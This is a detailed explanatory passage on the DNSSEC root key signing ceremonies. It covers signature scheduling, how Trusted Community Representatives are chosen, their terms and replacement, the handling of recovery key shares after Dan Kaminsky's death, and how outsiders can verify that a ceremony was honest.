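Ceremonies often depart from the script. The officer who wrote for LACNIC reported that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception since they took up the role two years earlier. Exceptions range from trivial slips to serious failures, and can be a mistake in the script, a missed step, an absent participant or an equipment fault.

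Under IANA's 2022 procedure, the ceremony administrator must consult the internal witness about how to respond to an exception, but makes the decision alone. In practice the decision seems more collective. According to IANA's description of the running order, staff consult the attendees, agree on a plan, carry it out and record the exception for the auditors. The volunteers therefore have a chance to object, although the procedure does not require their consent.

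A strict script is useful even when people don't follow it perfectly, because every change needs an explanation in the record. If staff improvised the whole session, an observer could hardly tell a harmless change from a suspicious one. But if exceptions are common, observers may get used to them and look less closely at an important one.

If a problem stops the ceremony, PTI can try again the next day, which it always keeps free. If the second attempt fails too, PTI schedules a new date.

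### Nine signatures that overlap

Each signature in the response is valid for 21 days, somewhat longer than the 2015 signature Cloudflare reproduced. The slots are ten days long, so each signature overlaps with the next. Wessels reproduces the dates for the last quarter of 2022, and four of the nine slots are enough to show the pattern.

| Slot | Signature starts | Signature expires | Zone signing keys published |
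|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 October | 22 October | 20826 and 18733 |
| 2 | 11 October | 1 November | 18733 |
| 8 | 10 December | 31 December | 18733 |
| 9 | 20 December | 10 January | 18733 and 00951 |

The first signature remained valid for 11 days after the second took effect, so Verisign had some time to fix any fault that kept it from publishing the second on time. The overlap also helps resolvers that have stored an older copy of the keys or whose clocks are slightly wrong.

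Verisign replaces its zone signing key every quarter, and the last column shows how it avoids a sudden change. It published the new key, 00951, in the ninth slot, before using it to sign the zone, which let resolvers fetch the key in advance. The previous key, 20826, remained available in the first slot of the quarter so that resolvers could still check records they had stored before the change.

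At the November 2026 ceremony in Culpeper, the group signed the root's keys for the first quarter of 2027. Under the same rules, the ninth slot of that quarter begins on 22 March, and its signature expires on 12 April. If PTI never held another ceremony, validating resolvers would begin to reject the root's keys on that date, five months after the ceremony.

Keeping signatures valid only briefly limits the damage if someone steals Verisign's private zone signing key. Verisign could replace the key, but the thief could still send resolvers an old set of keys that includes the stolen one. Resolvers would accept that set until the KSK's signature on it expired, at most 21 days after the signature became valid.

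This limit does not hold if the thief also has signatures meant for later slots. A thief who stole the whole response along with the private key could use each signature in turn until the end of the quarter. This is a good reason for IANA's rule that PTI and Verisign must protect the response from public exposure, even though Verisign eventually publishes the signatures it uses.

### Why there are four ceremonies a year at two sites

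PTI could hold fewer ceremonies if it made more signatures at each one. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that PTI made nine months' worth of signatures in April 2020 and again in February 2021, during the pandemic. A larger stock protects against travel bans and broken equipment. But Verisign must then create its future keys earlier and guard them for longer before use, and a thief could use a stolen set of responses for longer. If PTI makes extra responses in case of a disaster, the 2022 procedure requires it to withhold them until Verisign needs them.

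PTI holds ceremonies quarterly, matching the schedule on which Verisign changes its key. PTI normally holds them in El Segundo in January or February and in July or August, and in Culpeper in April or May and in October or November. It chooses each date about six months ahead, after asking the volunteers and staff when they are available.

All four ceremonies of 2026 followed this pattern. The times below are in minutes after the scheduled start and come from the log files listed on IANA's pages *Root KSK Ceremony 60*, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* and *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, and on the equivalent page for November.

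| Date in 2026 | Site | Quarter signed | Other planned work | HSM log begins | First signing run | Last signing run begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | El Segundo | April to June | Introduce a backup HSM | 70 | 126 | 139 |
| 30 April | Culpeper | July to September | Destroy two old HSMs | 64 | 104 | 114 |
| 12 August | El Segundo | October to December | Destroy two old HSMs | 72 | 121 | 137 |
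| 12 November | Culpeper | January to March 2027 | None | 52 | 85 | 99 |

In every case the group spent far longer preparing to sign than signing. The November ceremony, which had no other planned work, reached the first signature soonest.

Alternating between the sites lets PTI fully test each one every six months. If it used Culpeper for every ceremony and kept El Segundo only as a reserve, a jammed lock or a faulty HSM there might go unnoticed until an emergency. Alternating also means that each of the two groups of officers has to travel only twice a year.

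PTI leaves itself time to recover from a failed ceremony. Its procedure requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, so the ceremony for the first quarter of 2027 had to be held by 29 November. It was held 17 days before that deadline. The last signature from the August ceremony was valid until 10 January, so if the November ceremony had failed completely, PTI would have had 59 days to repair the fault or bring the other group of officers together in El Segundo.

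## How are the representatives chosen?

The representatives are volunteers who watch ICANN's staff, and that same staff chooses them. Anyone who does not work for the root's operators may apply, and the criteria are public, but no outside body elects, nominates or confirms the representatives. In 2010 ICANN picked 21 representatives and 13 backups from 61 applicants. Twelve of the 21 current representatives come from that first selection.

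### Eleven days in April 2010

The call for volunteers opened on 12 April 2010 and closed on 23 April, and it spread mostly through channels that people in the field already read. Abley posted it to a mailing list for North American network operators and warned that volunteers would need good written and spoken English (*Trusted Community Representatives*, Abley 2010). Someone forwarded ICANN's *Trusted Community Representatives Approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (2010) to an African list. With a week left, ICANN's chief operating officer, Brent, wrote to the chairs of ICANN's councils and committees to ask for help finding candidates (*Trusted Community Representatives*, Brent 2010). He said that ICANN would choose the representatives, and he asked for people committed to the security of the DNS who would reflect geographic diversity "as much as possible".

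Brent expected each representative to make up to four trips a year to the United States. IANA's *Launch FAQ* estimated one or two for an average crypto officer and said ICANN would not pay for the trips. Candidates without money of their own or an employer willing to pay had little reason to apply.

Masato Minda (民田, 2010) described his application in *TCRと私* ("TCRs and I"). Minda worked for JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. He described himself, gave contact details for three or four referees and chose the roles he would accept. ICANN later asked for his home address. He signed a declaration that he had not been involved in crime in the past 15 years and was not on trial. ICANN asked his referees how long they had known him and how they rated his suitability out of ten.

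Minda learned by email on the morning of 26 May that he was a crypto officer for El Segundo and should book his travel at once. The officers for Culpeper had three weeks to get there, which he thought was tight. As far as he could tell, ICANN vetted him only on his own declaration and the opinions of people he had named, although it may have made other enquiries without telling him.

The best evidence of how ICANN weighed the applications is a table in *DNS root key management*, a set of slides by Dmitry Burkov of Russia, who was one of the first officers at El Segundo. The table divides the applicants among the five regions used by the Internet's address registries. The last two columns below sort IANA's current list into the same regions.

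| Region | Applied, 2010 | Given a seat, 2010 | Backups, 2010 | Seats now | Backups now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 12 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| North America | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 20 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 61 | 21 | 13 | 21 | 12 |

Six of the nine applicants from Africa and Latin America got a seat (67%), compared with 11 of the 40 from North America and Europe (28%). ICANN seems to have given geography a lot of weight, though the numbers are small and the few applicants from Africa and Latin America may have been unusually strong.

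The table shows six successful candidates from Latin America and the Caribbean but only five applicants. The extra one may be Rudolph Daniel, one of the backups. *ICANN names trusted community representatives*, a report from the day before the first ceremony, listed him under the United Kingdom, while IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) lists him under St Vincent and the Grenadines. IANA's total is also uncertain by one, since its current pages put the 2010 intake at 35 but the archived lists contain 34 names.

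ICANN promised to publish "the precise methodology" of the selection before the signed root went into service, but it does not seem to have done so. Without that document, outsiders cannot tell how much referees' scores out of ten counted relative to candidates' nationalities, or who made the final choice.

### Filling a seat today

IANA now accepts applications at any time. The form asks for the applicant's citizenship, city of residence, job, employer, education and career, the names of two to four referees, and any preference between the two roles. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, staff keep each statement of interest on file and review them when a place falls vacant. Staff may occasionally write to unsuccessful applicants to ask whether they are still interested.

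A chosen candidate starts with provisional status. IANA may hire an outside firm to run a background check, with help from ICANN's human resources department. IANA's description doesn't specify what the check covers or what result would disqualify someone. A candidate who passes signs an agreement and a declaration, and IANA publishes the person's name and country. IANA also asks serving representatives to renew their background checks.

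Most newcomers first join a backup pool of about ten people. Backups must meet the same requirements as the active representatives and be ready to take over a seat immediately. Ten of the 13 backups from 2010 eventually got a seat, though the last of them, John Curran, waited until 2024.

This makes the first selection more important than its provisional status suggested. Four of today's representatives have served since 2010, and another eight were backups then. People who answered the eleven-day call therefore still hold more than half the seats, despite sixteen years of resignations and retirements.

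IANA judges applicants against seven criteria:

1. Integrity, objectivity and intelligence, with a reputation for sound judgement and an open mind.
2. An understanding of the DNS and of how DNSSEC could affect the Internet worldwide.
3. A contribution to the broadest cultural and geographic diversity that the other criteria allow.
4. Familiarity with domain and address registries, technical standards, policy-making, legal traditions and the public interest, and the many kinds of Internet user.
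5. Willingness to serve without pay.
6. The ability to communicate in written and spoken English.
7. No job with an organisation that manages the root zone, meaning PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

IANA says strong technical knowledge is "not the primary factor" in choosing representatives, and candidates may learn about its operations after they apply. This suits the work, which requires patience and a willingness to interrupt when something looks wrong.

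But not everyone with those qualities can easily meet the criteria. A notary or financial auditor might be better at watching a procedure than many DNS engineers, but would have trouble with the second and fourth criteria. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* is more explicit, asking for "recognized leaders in the community". The reasoning is that people who trust a well-known engineer will extend some of that trust to the key, though this works best among people who have heard of the engineer.

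### Why the exclusion no longer names a government

The 2010 exclusion listed ICANN, VeriSign and the US Department of Commerce. The current rule lists PTI instead of the department and no longer includes any government.

IANA does not give a reason or a date for the change. The new wording cannot be older than PTI, which dates from the end of US supervision in 2016. The criteria page also mentions "the first seven years of operations", which dates its text to about 2017. IANA last revised *Changes to TCR selection process* (2017) in April of that year. That document summarizes the changes since the original call, including the removal of the label "provisional" from the whole scheme. The most likely explanation is that IANA rewrote the rule in 2016 or 2017 and dropped the department because the department no longer had a role in managing the root.

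That is reasonable, but the rule now lets employees of any government apply, including those of the United States, where both facilities are located. IANA could confidentially reject an intelligence officer under the first criterion, for lack of objectivity, but it could also accept one.

ICANN evidently counted only current ties when deciding who was "affiliated". Vinton Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, became an officer at Culpeper in 2010, three years after he stepped down as chairman of ICANN's board. A waiting period of a few years would have been easy to add, but in 2010 it could have excluded Cerf, the scheme's most famous volunteer.

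### Seventeen countries, and a narrower profession

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 active representatives with a country code for each. They come from 17 countries: three from the United States, two each from Sweden and Czechia, and one from each of the other 14. The mix was similar at the start in 2010, when the 21 representatives came from 18 countries and four were from the United States.

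The share holders' seats added much of the geographic diversity in 2010. The 14 crypto officers came from 12 countries, and the seven share holders added six more countries: Burkina Faso, Canada, China, Czechia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Kingdom. Burkov doubted that the share holders were technically necessary, because the officers could generate a new root key from scratch after a catastrophe. He suspected that the role was by then mainly psychological or political. If he was right, these seats were an easy way to include more countries, since they seldom require travel.

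A count of countries is a rough measure, however. IANA's pages are inconsistent about whether the published country is one of citizenship or of residence, and the two could be on different continents for someone who has moved abroad. Some populous countries are also missing. The list includes no active, backup or retired representative from India, while Mauritius has had an officer at El Segundo since 2010.

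The backup pool is much less varied. Its 12 members come from six countries, with five from the United States and three from the Netherlands. None are from Latin America or the Caribbean. If the officers from Brazil and Chile both resigned next year, IANA would have to replace them with people from elsewhere or go back to the statements on file.

On 18 November 2025, ICANN announced eight appointments under the title "ICANN Welcomes Newly Appointed Trusted Community Representatives". Seven of the appointees joined the backup pool, bringing it from five members to 12. The eighth, Lodrina Cherne from the United States, took over an officer's seat at Culpeper, which changed hands on 13 November according to IANA's schedule. So far, only Cherne fits the description in a trade report, *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025), which said all eight would support the system by taking part in the ceremonies.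 The report also called them a "diverse global taskforce" from four continents, which is the correct number, but four of the eight are from the United States and a fifth is from Canada.

The representatives' professions are harder to measure than their nationalities, because IANA asks every applicant for a job title and an employer but publishes neither. The well-known representatives seem to come from a fairly small professional community. Minda worked for a national domain registry, and Curran has long run ARIN, the registry that allocates addresses in North America. Dan Kaminsky, one of the first share holders, was the security researcher who revealed in 2008 how easily an attacker could poison a resolver's cache. The fourth criterion also favors this community, since few people outside registries, network operators and standards bodies know how all of those institutions work.

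Registry employees have good reason to care about the root key, because an error with it could make their registries' domains unreachable. But registries also depend on PTI to process changes to their entries in the root zone, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The exclusion rule doesn't cover that kind of dependence.

The community is also small enough that the people who run the system can be friends with the people who watch it. An ICANN employee who shared the November 2025 announcement with a regional mailing list congratulated "our dear friend and community member from Morocco", Nabil Benamar, in a thread that also includes Hezzah (2025). This isn't improper, and the employee may have had no say in the choice, but an auditor who received the same message from a client's staff would probably have to disclose it.

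### The operator picks its own overseers

The word "representative" is misleading if it suggests a mandate, because no group of Internet users elects these volunteers, instructs them or can recall them. Burkov wrote that the officers were above all "supervisors or witnesses", not "key holders or keepers", and "witness" more accurately describes most of what they do.

The selection is a more serious problem than the name. The volunteers are there so that the public doesn't have to rely on ICANN's word, but it still has to trust ICANN to choose independent people. IANA doesn't name the people who read the applications. It keeps candidates' identities, referees' recommendations and the discussions secret unless both sides agree to release them. In 2010 it promised to publish the candidates' names and citizenship, but it now promises this only for those it selects, so outsiders can't compare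 them with the people it didn't select.

ICANN could weaken the check by preferring agreeable candidates, perhaps without noticing, even if none of them were corruptible. The call for volunteers describes the representatives as "ambassadors" who report back that the key "is being managed in an appropriate and trustworthy way", but does not mention what they should report if the key is being managed badly. A candidate who has often quarreled with ICANN in public might seem a poor ambassador, even though ICANN's critics might find that person the most convincing witness.

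Having a single selector also weakens the three-of-seven rule, because one bad selector could affect every seat.

A deliberate plot would still be slow and fairly easy to notice. ICANN would have to place three compliant people at the same site over several years, as seats came free, and publish their names. The representatives' colleagues have known them for a long time, so an obvious stooge would attract comment. Mild deference to the operator would be much harder to spot.

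Some critics thought that the whole question mattered little. CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature, Almost There!*, written after applications closed in 2010, called the volunteers' role "a nice attempt at formal transparency, but far from essential". On its analysis, someone need fear a subverted root signature only if they distrust the US government and its partners and also believe that somebody is singling out their own traffic. If too few people volunteered, it would have accepted insiders, or outsiders with no DNS background, and worried less about geography. (The article also asked for support for a rival project to sign the root data unofficially, so its author was not a neutral judge.)

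There was no shortage of applicants, with almost three for every seat. The volunteers are there to reassure people who distrust the US government and think they could be targets, but in 2010 those people had to accept witnesses chosen by a contractor of that government.

### What another method would cost

There is a decent case for letting IANA choose the representatives. It needs people who will answer emails about dates, keep their passports valid and attend the ceremonies, and its staff are well placed to judge who will. Referees are franker in confidence. Volunteers with a reputation to lose have a reason to speak up, whoever appointed them. The method has also kept the seats out of politics. If governments or rival factions could win them, people might come to see a crypto officer's key as a share of control over the root, which it does not give.

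Electing the representatives would require a list of eligible voters, and nobody keeps a list of Internet users. ICANN tried something similar in 2000, when it let members of the public around the world vote online for five of its directors, but it soon abandoned the method.

A more practical option is delegation, in which regional address registries or groups of Internet users, rather than ICANN, could name some of the crypto officers. The IETF, which writes the Internet's technical standards, already appoints its own member of a committee that advises ICANN's board on changes to the root zone. *RFC 8128* (Morgan, 2017) sets out the procedure, under which the appointee serves for one year as a representative or delegate of the IETF. One drawback of a similar arrangement for crypto officers is that annual changes would mean frequent handovers of keys and credentials. ICANN itself once had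 short terms in mind, however. *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (Lamb, 2010), a set of slides by its DNSSEC programme manager, said that terms would be annual if the first ceremony went well. Another drawback is that delegates would come largely from the same profession, and some from organisations that do business with ICANN.

A third possibility is ICANN's Nominating Committee, which fills some of the seats on the organisation's boards and councils. It received 106 applications in 2025, according to *ICANN's NomCom Announces 2025 Selection* (Neylon, 2025). Its final report for the year, which ICANN (2025) announced, covers its criteria, outreach, preselection process and choices. The following round was due to fill a seat on the board of PTI. The committee that can choose a PTI director therefore reports publicly on its work, whereas IANA does not name the people who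 choose the volunteers who watch PTI's staff.

IANA could adopt similar reporting without setting up a committee. After each round, it could publish how many people applied, which regions and professions they came from, who assessed them and how. This would not expose referees or embarrass unsuccessful candidates. Burkov's slides already gave the regional figures for 2010.

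## How are representatives replaced, and what happens when one dies or loses a card?

IANA may retire a crypto officer who has served for more than five years. Recovery key share holders have no time limit, and three of them have held a card since 2010. Most replacements are planned handovers at a ceremony. The exception followed the death of Dan Kaminsky, a share holder, in April 2021. IANA took just over a year to replace him.

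### No end date and no expenses

ICANN admitted in its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) that the original proposal did not specify how long representatives would serve. The first volunteers had signed up for a year at a time, as IANA later wrote, but no rule ended their terms, so almost all of them stayed. Of the 21, only Vinton Cerf had left by January 2014, having given up his seat at Culpeper in 2013.

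Edward Lewis, then an officer at El Segundo, thought the role was mostly fine, but his *Comments on the role of Trusted Community Representatives* (2014) identified two serious flaws. One was that ICANN had no procedure for removing an officer who stopped coming to ceremonies. It could replace someone who was unable to serve, but it had never defined what that meant, so an officer could miss one ceremony after another without breaking a rule.

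The other flaw was that ICANN paid no travel expenses, on the grounds that this kept the volunteers independent. Subramanian Moonesamy, an officer from Mauritius, told ICANN that he had missed the February 2012 ceremony because he had no money for the trip. In a reply with the same title as ICANN's review, Moonesamy (2014) blamed the lack of travel money for the difficulty of getting four officers to each session in El Segundo.

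### The 2014 consultation

In January 2014 ICANN asked the public whether the volunteers had done their job of ensuring trust in the key and whether there were enough of them. It also asked whether they should have to attend a minimum number of ceremonies, whether ICANN should introduce term limits or some other rotation, and whether volunteers should continue to pay their own expenses.

The ICANN (2014) archive contains replies from 16 people and groups. Eight were serving crypto officers and two were backups, so most replies came from people with a personal stake in the answers. None of the seven share holders replied.

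Several officers pointed out that ICANN already paid the auditors who watch the ceremonies, and nobody considered the auditors compromised. Linton (2014), in *Comments on TCR model*, found it insulting to imply that money from ICANN would compromise volunteers. He flew 12 to 14 hours each way for up to two days of work and stayed in a fairly cheap hotel near Los Angeles airport. Gudmundsson (2014), in *ICANN TCR consultation*, added that employers were paying for some officers, who would lose the money if they changed jobs. By that account, the old policy avoided a possible dependence on ICANN but left some officers dependent on their employers.

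Martin Levy, a network engineer who had observed a ceremony, agreed that volunteers could not be expected to fund themselves but was uneasy about every alternative. In *A response to: Trusted Community Representation for Root KSK*, Levy (2014) wanted the money to come from outside ICANN, through a fund that hid donors and recipients from each other. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee (2014), which represents individual Internet users, reported that some of its members favoured an independent fund, while others saw no need for a new source of travel money.

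The comparison with auditors is imperfect, because an audit firm is also bound by professional rules and has a licence to protect. But a paid flight to Los Angeles gives an officer little incentive to act improperly, and refusing to pay for travel excluded good candidates. Levy's fund would have been even better, because an officer who relies on ICANN for the fare also needs ICANN's money to meet any attendance requirement.

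Reid (2014), in *Comments on TCR Review*, called rotation of the representatives "absolutely essential" and suggested staggered terms of five to seven years. Gudmundsson proposed the same length. Linton thought rotation would stop volunteers becoming complacent, while Lewis wanted "new blood" to strengthen their work as auditors. Aina (2014), in *My comments on the review of the TCRs*, was doubtful and wondered whether staff might eventually run the ceremonies alone, with outsiders free to watch. The At-Large committee was also divided on rotation, but it wanted anyone serving indefinitely to keep disclosing conflicts of interest, in case an interest group captured the role.

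### Why three officers are too few to detect tampering

Olaf Kolkman, an officer at Culpeper, made the best argument for a minimum level of attendance. In *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning* (2014), he pointed out that detecting misuse of the key takes more officers than running a ceremony.

Suppose an intruder secretly opened three officers' bags between ceremonies and used the cards to activate an HSM. If five of the seven officers inspect their bags at the next ceremony, only two bags go unchecked. Two cards cannot activate the device, so at least one of the bags the intruder opened gets checked. If only four officers come, the three unchecked bags could be the ones the intruder opened. In general, with *n* officers and a threshold of *m*, at least *n* − *m* + 1 must inspect their bags, which here is 7 − 3 + 1 = 5.

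ICANN usually aimed for four officers at each ceremony. Each site holds two ceremonies a year, which makes eight visits, enough for all seven officers to come once. But if the same four came both times, the other three officers' bags would go unchecked for the whole year. Eklund Löwinder, who thought she had attended more ceremonies than anyone, also wanted officers to come at least once a year to check their cards (*In response to public consultation*, 2014).

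### The rules since 2017

In June 2014 ICANN announced its conclusions at a meeting in London. According to Davies's *IANA Update to the ccNSO*, ICANN would start paying for travel in the 2015 financial year, introduce term limits and set a minimum level of participation. It also planned technical changes that would let it appoint more representatives.

ICANN began paying existing representatives' travel costs in 2014, but it did not introduce compulsory retirement or offer newcomers the same support until 2017. By then it had still not found an acceptable way to let more volunteers perform at each ceremony. In a notice of 13 May 2017, Davies promised to phase in compulsory retirement, aiming for a mix of veterans and newer officers. Abley (2017) forwarded the notice to an African mailing list under the title *New TCR Selection Process*.

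Under the term limit in IANA's current criteria, an officer becomes eligible for mandatory retirement after more than five years of active service, but IANA decides when to retire them. It will retire no more than one such officer at each regular ceremony. If several are eligible, it must begin with the longest-serving. It breaks ties by choosing the officer who has attended the fewest ceremonies, then the one who has been absent longest, and finally the one whose departure would most benefit diversity.

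An officer who resigns must continue serving until IANA has found a successor and inducted that person at a ceremony. IANA may dismiss an officer who misses a whole year of ceremonies. Retired officers can apply to join the backup pool, where they may stay indefinitely.

These criteria apply only to crypto officers. A share holder can keep a card for life, as long as they still meet the role's conditions.

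### Five years without a replacement

The first replacement of a crypto officer after the new limits were announced took place on 12 May 2022, one day short of five years after Davies's notice. IANA's list of ceremonies shows no other change of crypto officer between February 2016 and then. The pandemic explains only part of the delay, because the new officer, Ondřej Filip, had expected to take over in April 2020, already almost three years after the notice.

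IANA then replaced 11 officers between May 2022 and November 2025, including nine of the ten who remained from 2010. All seven seats at Culpeper got new holders in that period.

The 13 original officers who have left served a median of 12 years and an average of 10.6, counted in whole calendar years from the dates on IANA's roster. Four (Cerf, Lewis, Linton and Minda) left within five years, and the other nine stayed for at least 12. The table is current as of November 2026.

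| Group of seven | Left from 2010 | Median service so far | Served more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, Culpeper | 0 | 3 years | 0 |
| Crypto officers, El Segundo | 1 | 4 years | 3 |
| Recovery key share holders | 3 | 9 years | 4 |

Moonesamy is the last original officer. The three original share holders are Ondřej Surý of Czechia, Jiankang Yao of China and Bevil Wooding of Trinidad and Tobago.

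The roster doesn't distinguish resignations from compulsory retirements, but the order of departures gives some clues. Nicolas Antoniello left El Segundo in 2022 after six years, while four colleagues there had served for 12. Christopher Griffiths left Culpeper in 2023 after ten years, while two officers there had served for 13. Under the rule that the longest-serving representatives retire first, neither was due to leave next, so both probably resigned or could no longer serve.

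The distinction between resignation and compulsory retirement also matters for ceremony 56, in February 2025, when IANA replaced João Damas and Carlos Martinez at El Segundo on the same day. Both had served since 2010. IANA's criteria limit compulsory retirements to one per ceremony but allow for more than one resignation at a time. IANA therefore followed its rules if both men resigned, but broke the limit if it compelled both to retire. If one resigned and the other was compelled to retire, it broke a different provision, under which replacing someone who resigns takes the place of any retirement in that period.

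Two resignations after 15 years would be unsurprising, and IANA had also replaced two officers together at Culpeper in November 2022. But outsiders cannot check whether IANA kept to the limit, because it does not publish even a one-word reason for each departure.

### Handovers and yearly photographs

An officer's last duty is to transfer the credentials to a successor at a final ceremony. Replacing an officer can take years. Filip answered the first call for volunteers in 2010 and attended the second ceremony as a witness. IANA told him in November 2018 that he was a candidate for the backup pool and admitted him in September 2019, after a background check. In February 2020 it chose him for a seat at Culpeper, but he did not take it until May 2022, so his predecessor, Kolkman, stayed two years longer than planned.

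At that ceremony, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022), staff also planned to reissue the officers' credentials, install a new share holder and destroy an old HSM. Combining such tasks makes sense when participants have to travel overseas, though a longer agenda gives witnesses more to follow.

Share holders do not regularly attend ceremonies, so IANA checks once a year that they still have their cards. It sends each one a secret phrase, and the share holder returns a photograph of the card with the phrase, according to IANA. A holder who had lost the card could not reuse last year's photograph, because it would show the wrong phrase.

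The photograph shows that the holder has a card in a bag, but not that the chip still works. IANA therefore asks share holders to travel to a ceremony every five years so that staff can test or update the card. Share holders, officers and backups must also supply documents for a new background check every five years.

IANA's public list of ceremonies up to July 2025 shows no separate entries for the five-yearly test of the share holders' cards, and only one reissue of those cards, in April 2024. Staff may have tested cards during other work without listing it. If they did not, some holders could have kept an untested card for almost 14 years.

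### Dan Kaminsky's card

Slashdot's *How Should We Honor the Legacy of Dan Kaminsky?* reported that Kaminsky died at 42. In October 2021, at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)*, Davies called him "arguably our most high-profile recovery key shareholder".

Kaminsky's death did not affect the signing of the root, but it reduced the margin for recovering the key after a disaster. If nobody could retrieve his card in time, six shares would be left. Recovery needs five, so ICANN could do without only one more.

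Kaminsky's empty seat disproportionately reduced the chance of assembling the five share holders needed. If each holder has a 0.8 chance of being available, as in the earlier illustration, at least five of seven can come 85 percent of the time. With six holders, the chance is 0.8⁶ + 6·0.8⁵·0.2, or about 66 percent. With five, all of them must come, and the chance drops to 33 percent. The seat was also empty while the pandemic made travel harder for the other holders.

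IANA's handover rules did not fit this case, because a departing share holder is supposed to bring the card to a final ceremony. Keeping the card in a bank deposit box, as IANA recommends, makes the problem worse, because after a death the family and IANA may be unable to open the box until the legal formalities are complete. That could easily take longer than the 48 to 72 hours in which IANA hopes to hold an emergency ceremony.

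David Lawrence took over Kaminsky's seat on 12 May 2022. The published agenda does not mention Kaminsky's card, but Lawrence probably received it, because a share from a new division of the key would not work with the six old ones.

The earlier example shows why. The secret was 5, the random numbers were 3 and 2, and the first three holders had 10, 6 and 6. If staff divide the same secret again with the random numbers 1 and 1, the new shares are 7, 11 and 4, which also give 5 when combined. But if the first holder brings the old 10 instead of the new 7, the calculation is 3·10 − 3·11 + 4 = 1 instead of 5.

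So if IANA had created a new set of shares for Lawrence in 2022, the other six share holders would have needed new cards too. The agenda for that day lists new credentials only for the officers, and the share holders' cards were not reissued until April 2024. Most likely, the original card was returned and Lawrence took it over. Staff could also have given him a copy of the same share, if they had one, or left him without a working card for two years, which would be much worse.

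### When a second card goes missing

IANA begins planning to divide the recovery key again if "more than one" share is lost. After two losses, five shares remain, the minimum needed to read the backups.

While any HSM still works, staff should be able to have it export a fresh set, whatever has happened to the old cards, so starting to plan that late is less dangerous than it sounds. The danger is that a disaster destroys the HSMs while IANA is still arranging for seven people to travel to the United States. Starting after the first loss would shorten that period but would require a few more long flights.

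If staff divide the same secret again, the old cards can still be used to recover it. In the small example, the old shares 10, 6 and 6 still give 5 after new ones are issued. IANA would therefore have to collect and destroy the surviving old cards, or change the recovery key. If two of seven cards were missing and staff destroyed the other five, whoever found the missing two would still lack three of the five cards needed.

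In April 2024 IANA replaced two share holders, Moussa Guebre and Norm Ritchie, and reissued all the share holders' cards at the same ceremony. The next day it introduced the new Luna HSMs and generated KSK-2024. Combining the work saved the volunteers a trip, and reissuing the cards replaced any that had failed unnoticed.

### How long should someone serve?

An officer who attends once or twice a year sees only five to ten ceremonies in five years. An officer who has watched twenty is better able to judge whether a departure from the script is harmless or worrying, and less likely to defer to staff who know the equipment. Officers also have to trust one another, as Linton pointed out, which is harder if most of them are new.

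Volunteers who serve for a long time may come to know the staff too well and stop checking carefully. Nobody in the 2014 consultation offered evidence that this had happened, though the people involved would be slow to notice it. The concern is weaker for share holders, because they rarely meet the staff and their main task is to look after a card. Frequent rotation would add handovers without making anyone a better witness, and regular tests of the cards would do more good.

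El Segundo has the mix of veterans and newcomers that Davies wanted in 2017, but Culpeper's seven officers all first took their seats in May 2022 or later, so none was serving when ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018. They joined in stages, with the first becoming eligible for retirement in May 2027 and the last in November 2030, so IANA need not replace them all at once.

A more awkward problem is that every officer past the five-year mark serves for as long as IANA likes. Moonesamy warned in 2014 that ICANN might act against an officer whose honest assessment did not suit its interests. He is now first in line for retirement at El Segundo, but IANA has kept him on through all three ceremonies held there since it replaced Damas and Martinez. That is some evidence against his fear, and the rule of retiring the longest-serving officers first also makes it hard to single out a critic.

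A fixed term would protect officers better than IANA's restraint does. If each site replaced one officer a year, each of its seven officers could serve for seven years, which is within the range that Reid and Gudmundsson proposed. Each site's other ceremony that year could be used to replace anyone who resigned, fell ill or died.

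## How can outsiders check that a ceremony was honest?

An outsider can download the software that the ceremony laptop runs and compare its fingerprint with the one recorded in the room. They can also confirm that the root zone carries the signatures the group made on camera. But nobody outside ICANN can directly confirm that the key stayed unused between ceremonies. The public relies instead on numbered bags, the volunteers who inspect them, and an accounting firm that ICANN pays.

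### Recordings, scripts and logs

For the 11 February 2026 ceremony in El Segundo, IANA published the live broadcast, the proposed and annotated scripts, three signing logs, one log each from the laptop and the HSM, and about 11 gigabytes of footage from three audit cameras.

These records are most useful when someone compares them. The name of the first signing log gives the time as 20:06:23 UTC, so the footage should show the administrator starting the signing program at about 12:06 local time. The witness should have written about the same time next to that step in the script. Two more runs followed, at 12:14 and 12:18. To hide a fourth, someone would have to make the laptop's log, the HSM's log, the annotated script and the footage all agree. A viewer might also have saved a copy of the live broadcast, which staff could not edit.

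Staff make nearly all of these records, which weakens them as a check. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025), the system administrator collects the video, the ceremony administrator collects the signing logs, and the internal witness's annotated script is the official log. At least two people in different roles must then review the logs for anomalies, but both can be employees. The video can show the screen and people's hands but not what the program does inside the laptop.

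Few outsiders are likely to watch several hours of people comparing serial numbers. Olaf Kolkman, then an officer at Culpeper, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" (Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*). Even with a small audience, the footage has some deterrent value, because dishonest staff could not know who might examine it later. IANA must keep the audit data for at least ten years. But actual checks are a stronger safeguard than the possibility of them, and a few people who regularly compared the records and published the results would do more good than a larger audience for the broadcast.

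### The months between ceremonies

The public recordings cover roughly ten hours a year at each site, or about 0.1 percent of the time, and a thief would presumably act outside those hours.

Like the officers, viewers can note the number on an HSM's new bag at the end of one ceremony and check that it matches the number on the bag that comes out of the safe the next time staff use that device. A match is not proof, because a skilled intruder might have opened the bag without leaving a visible mark or obtained a duplicate with the same number. Viewers also have to rely on the camera and can't inspect the plastic up close as the volunteers can.

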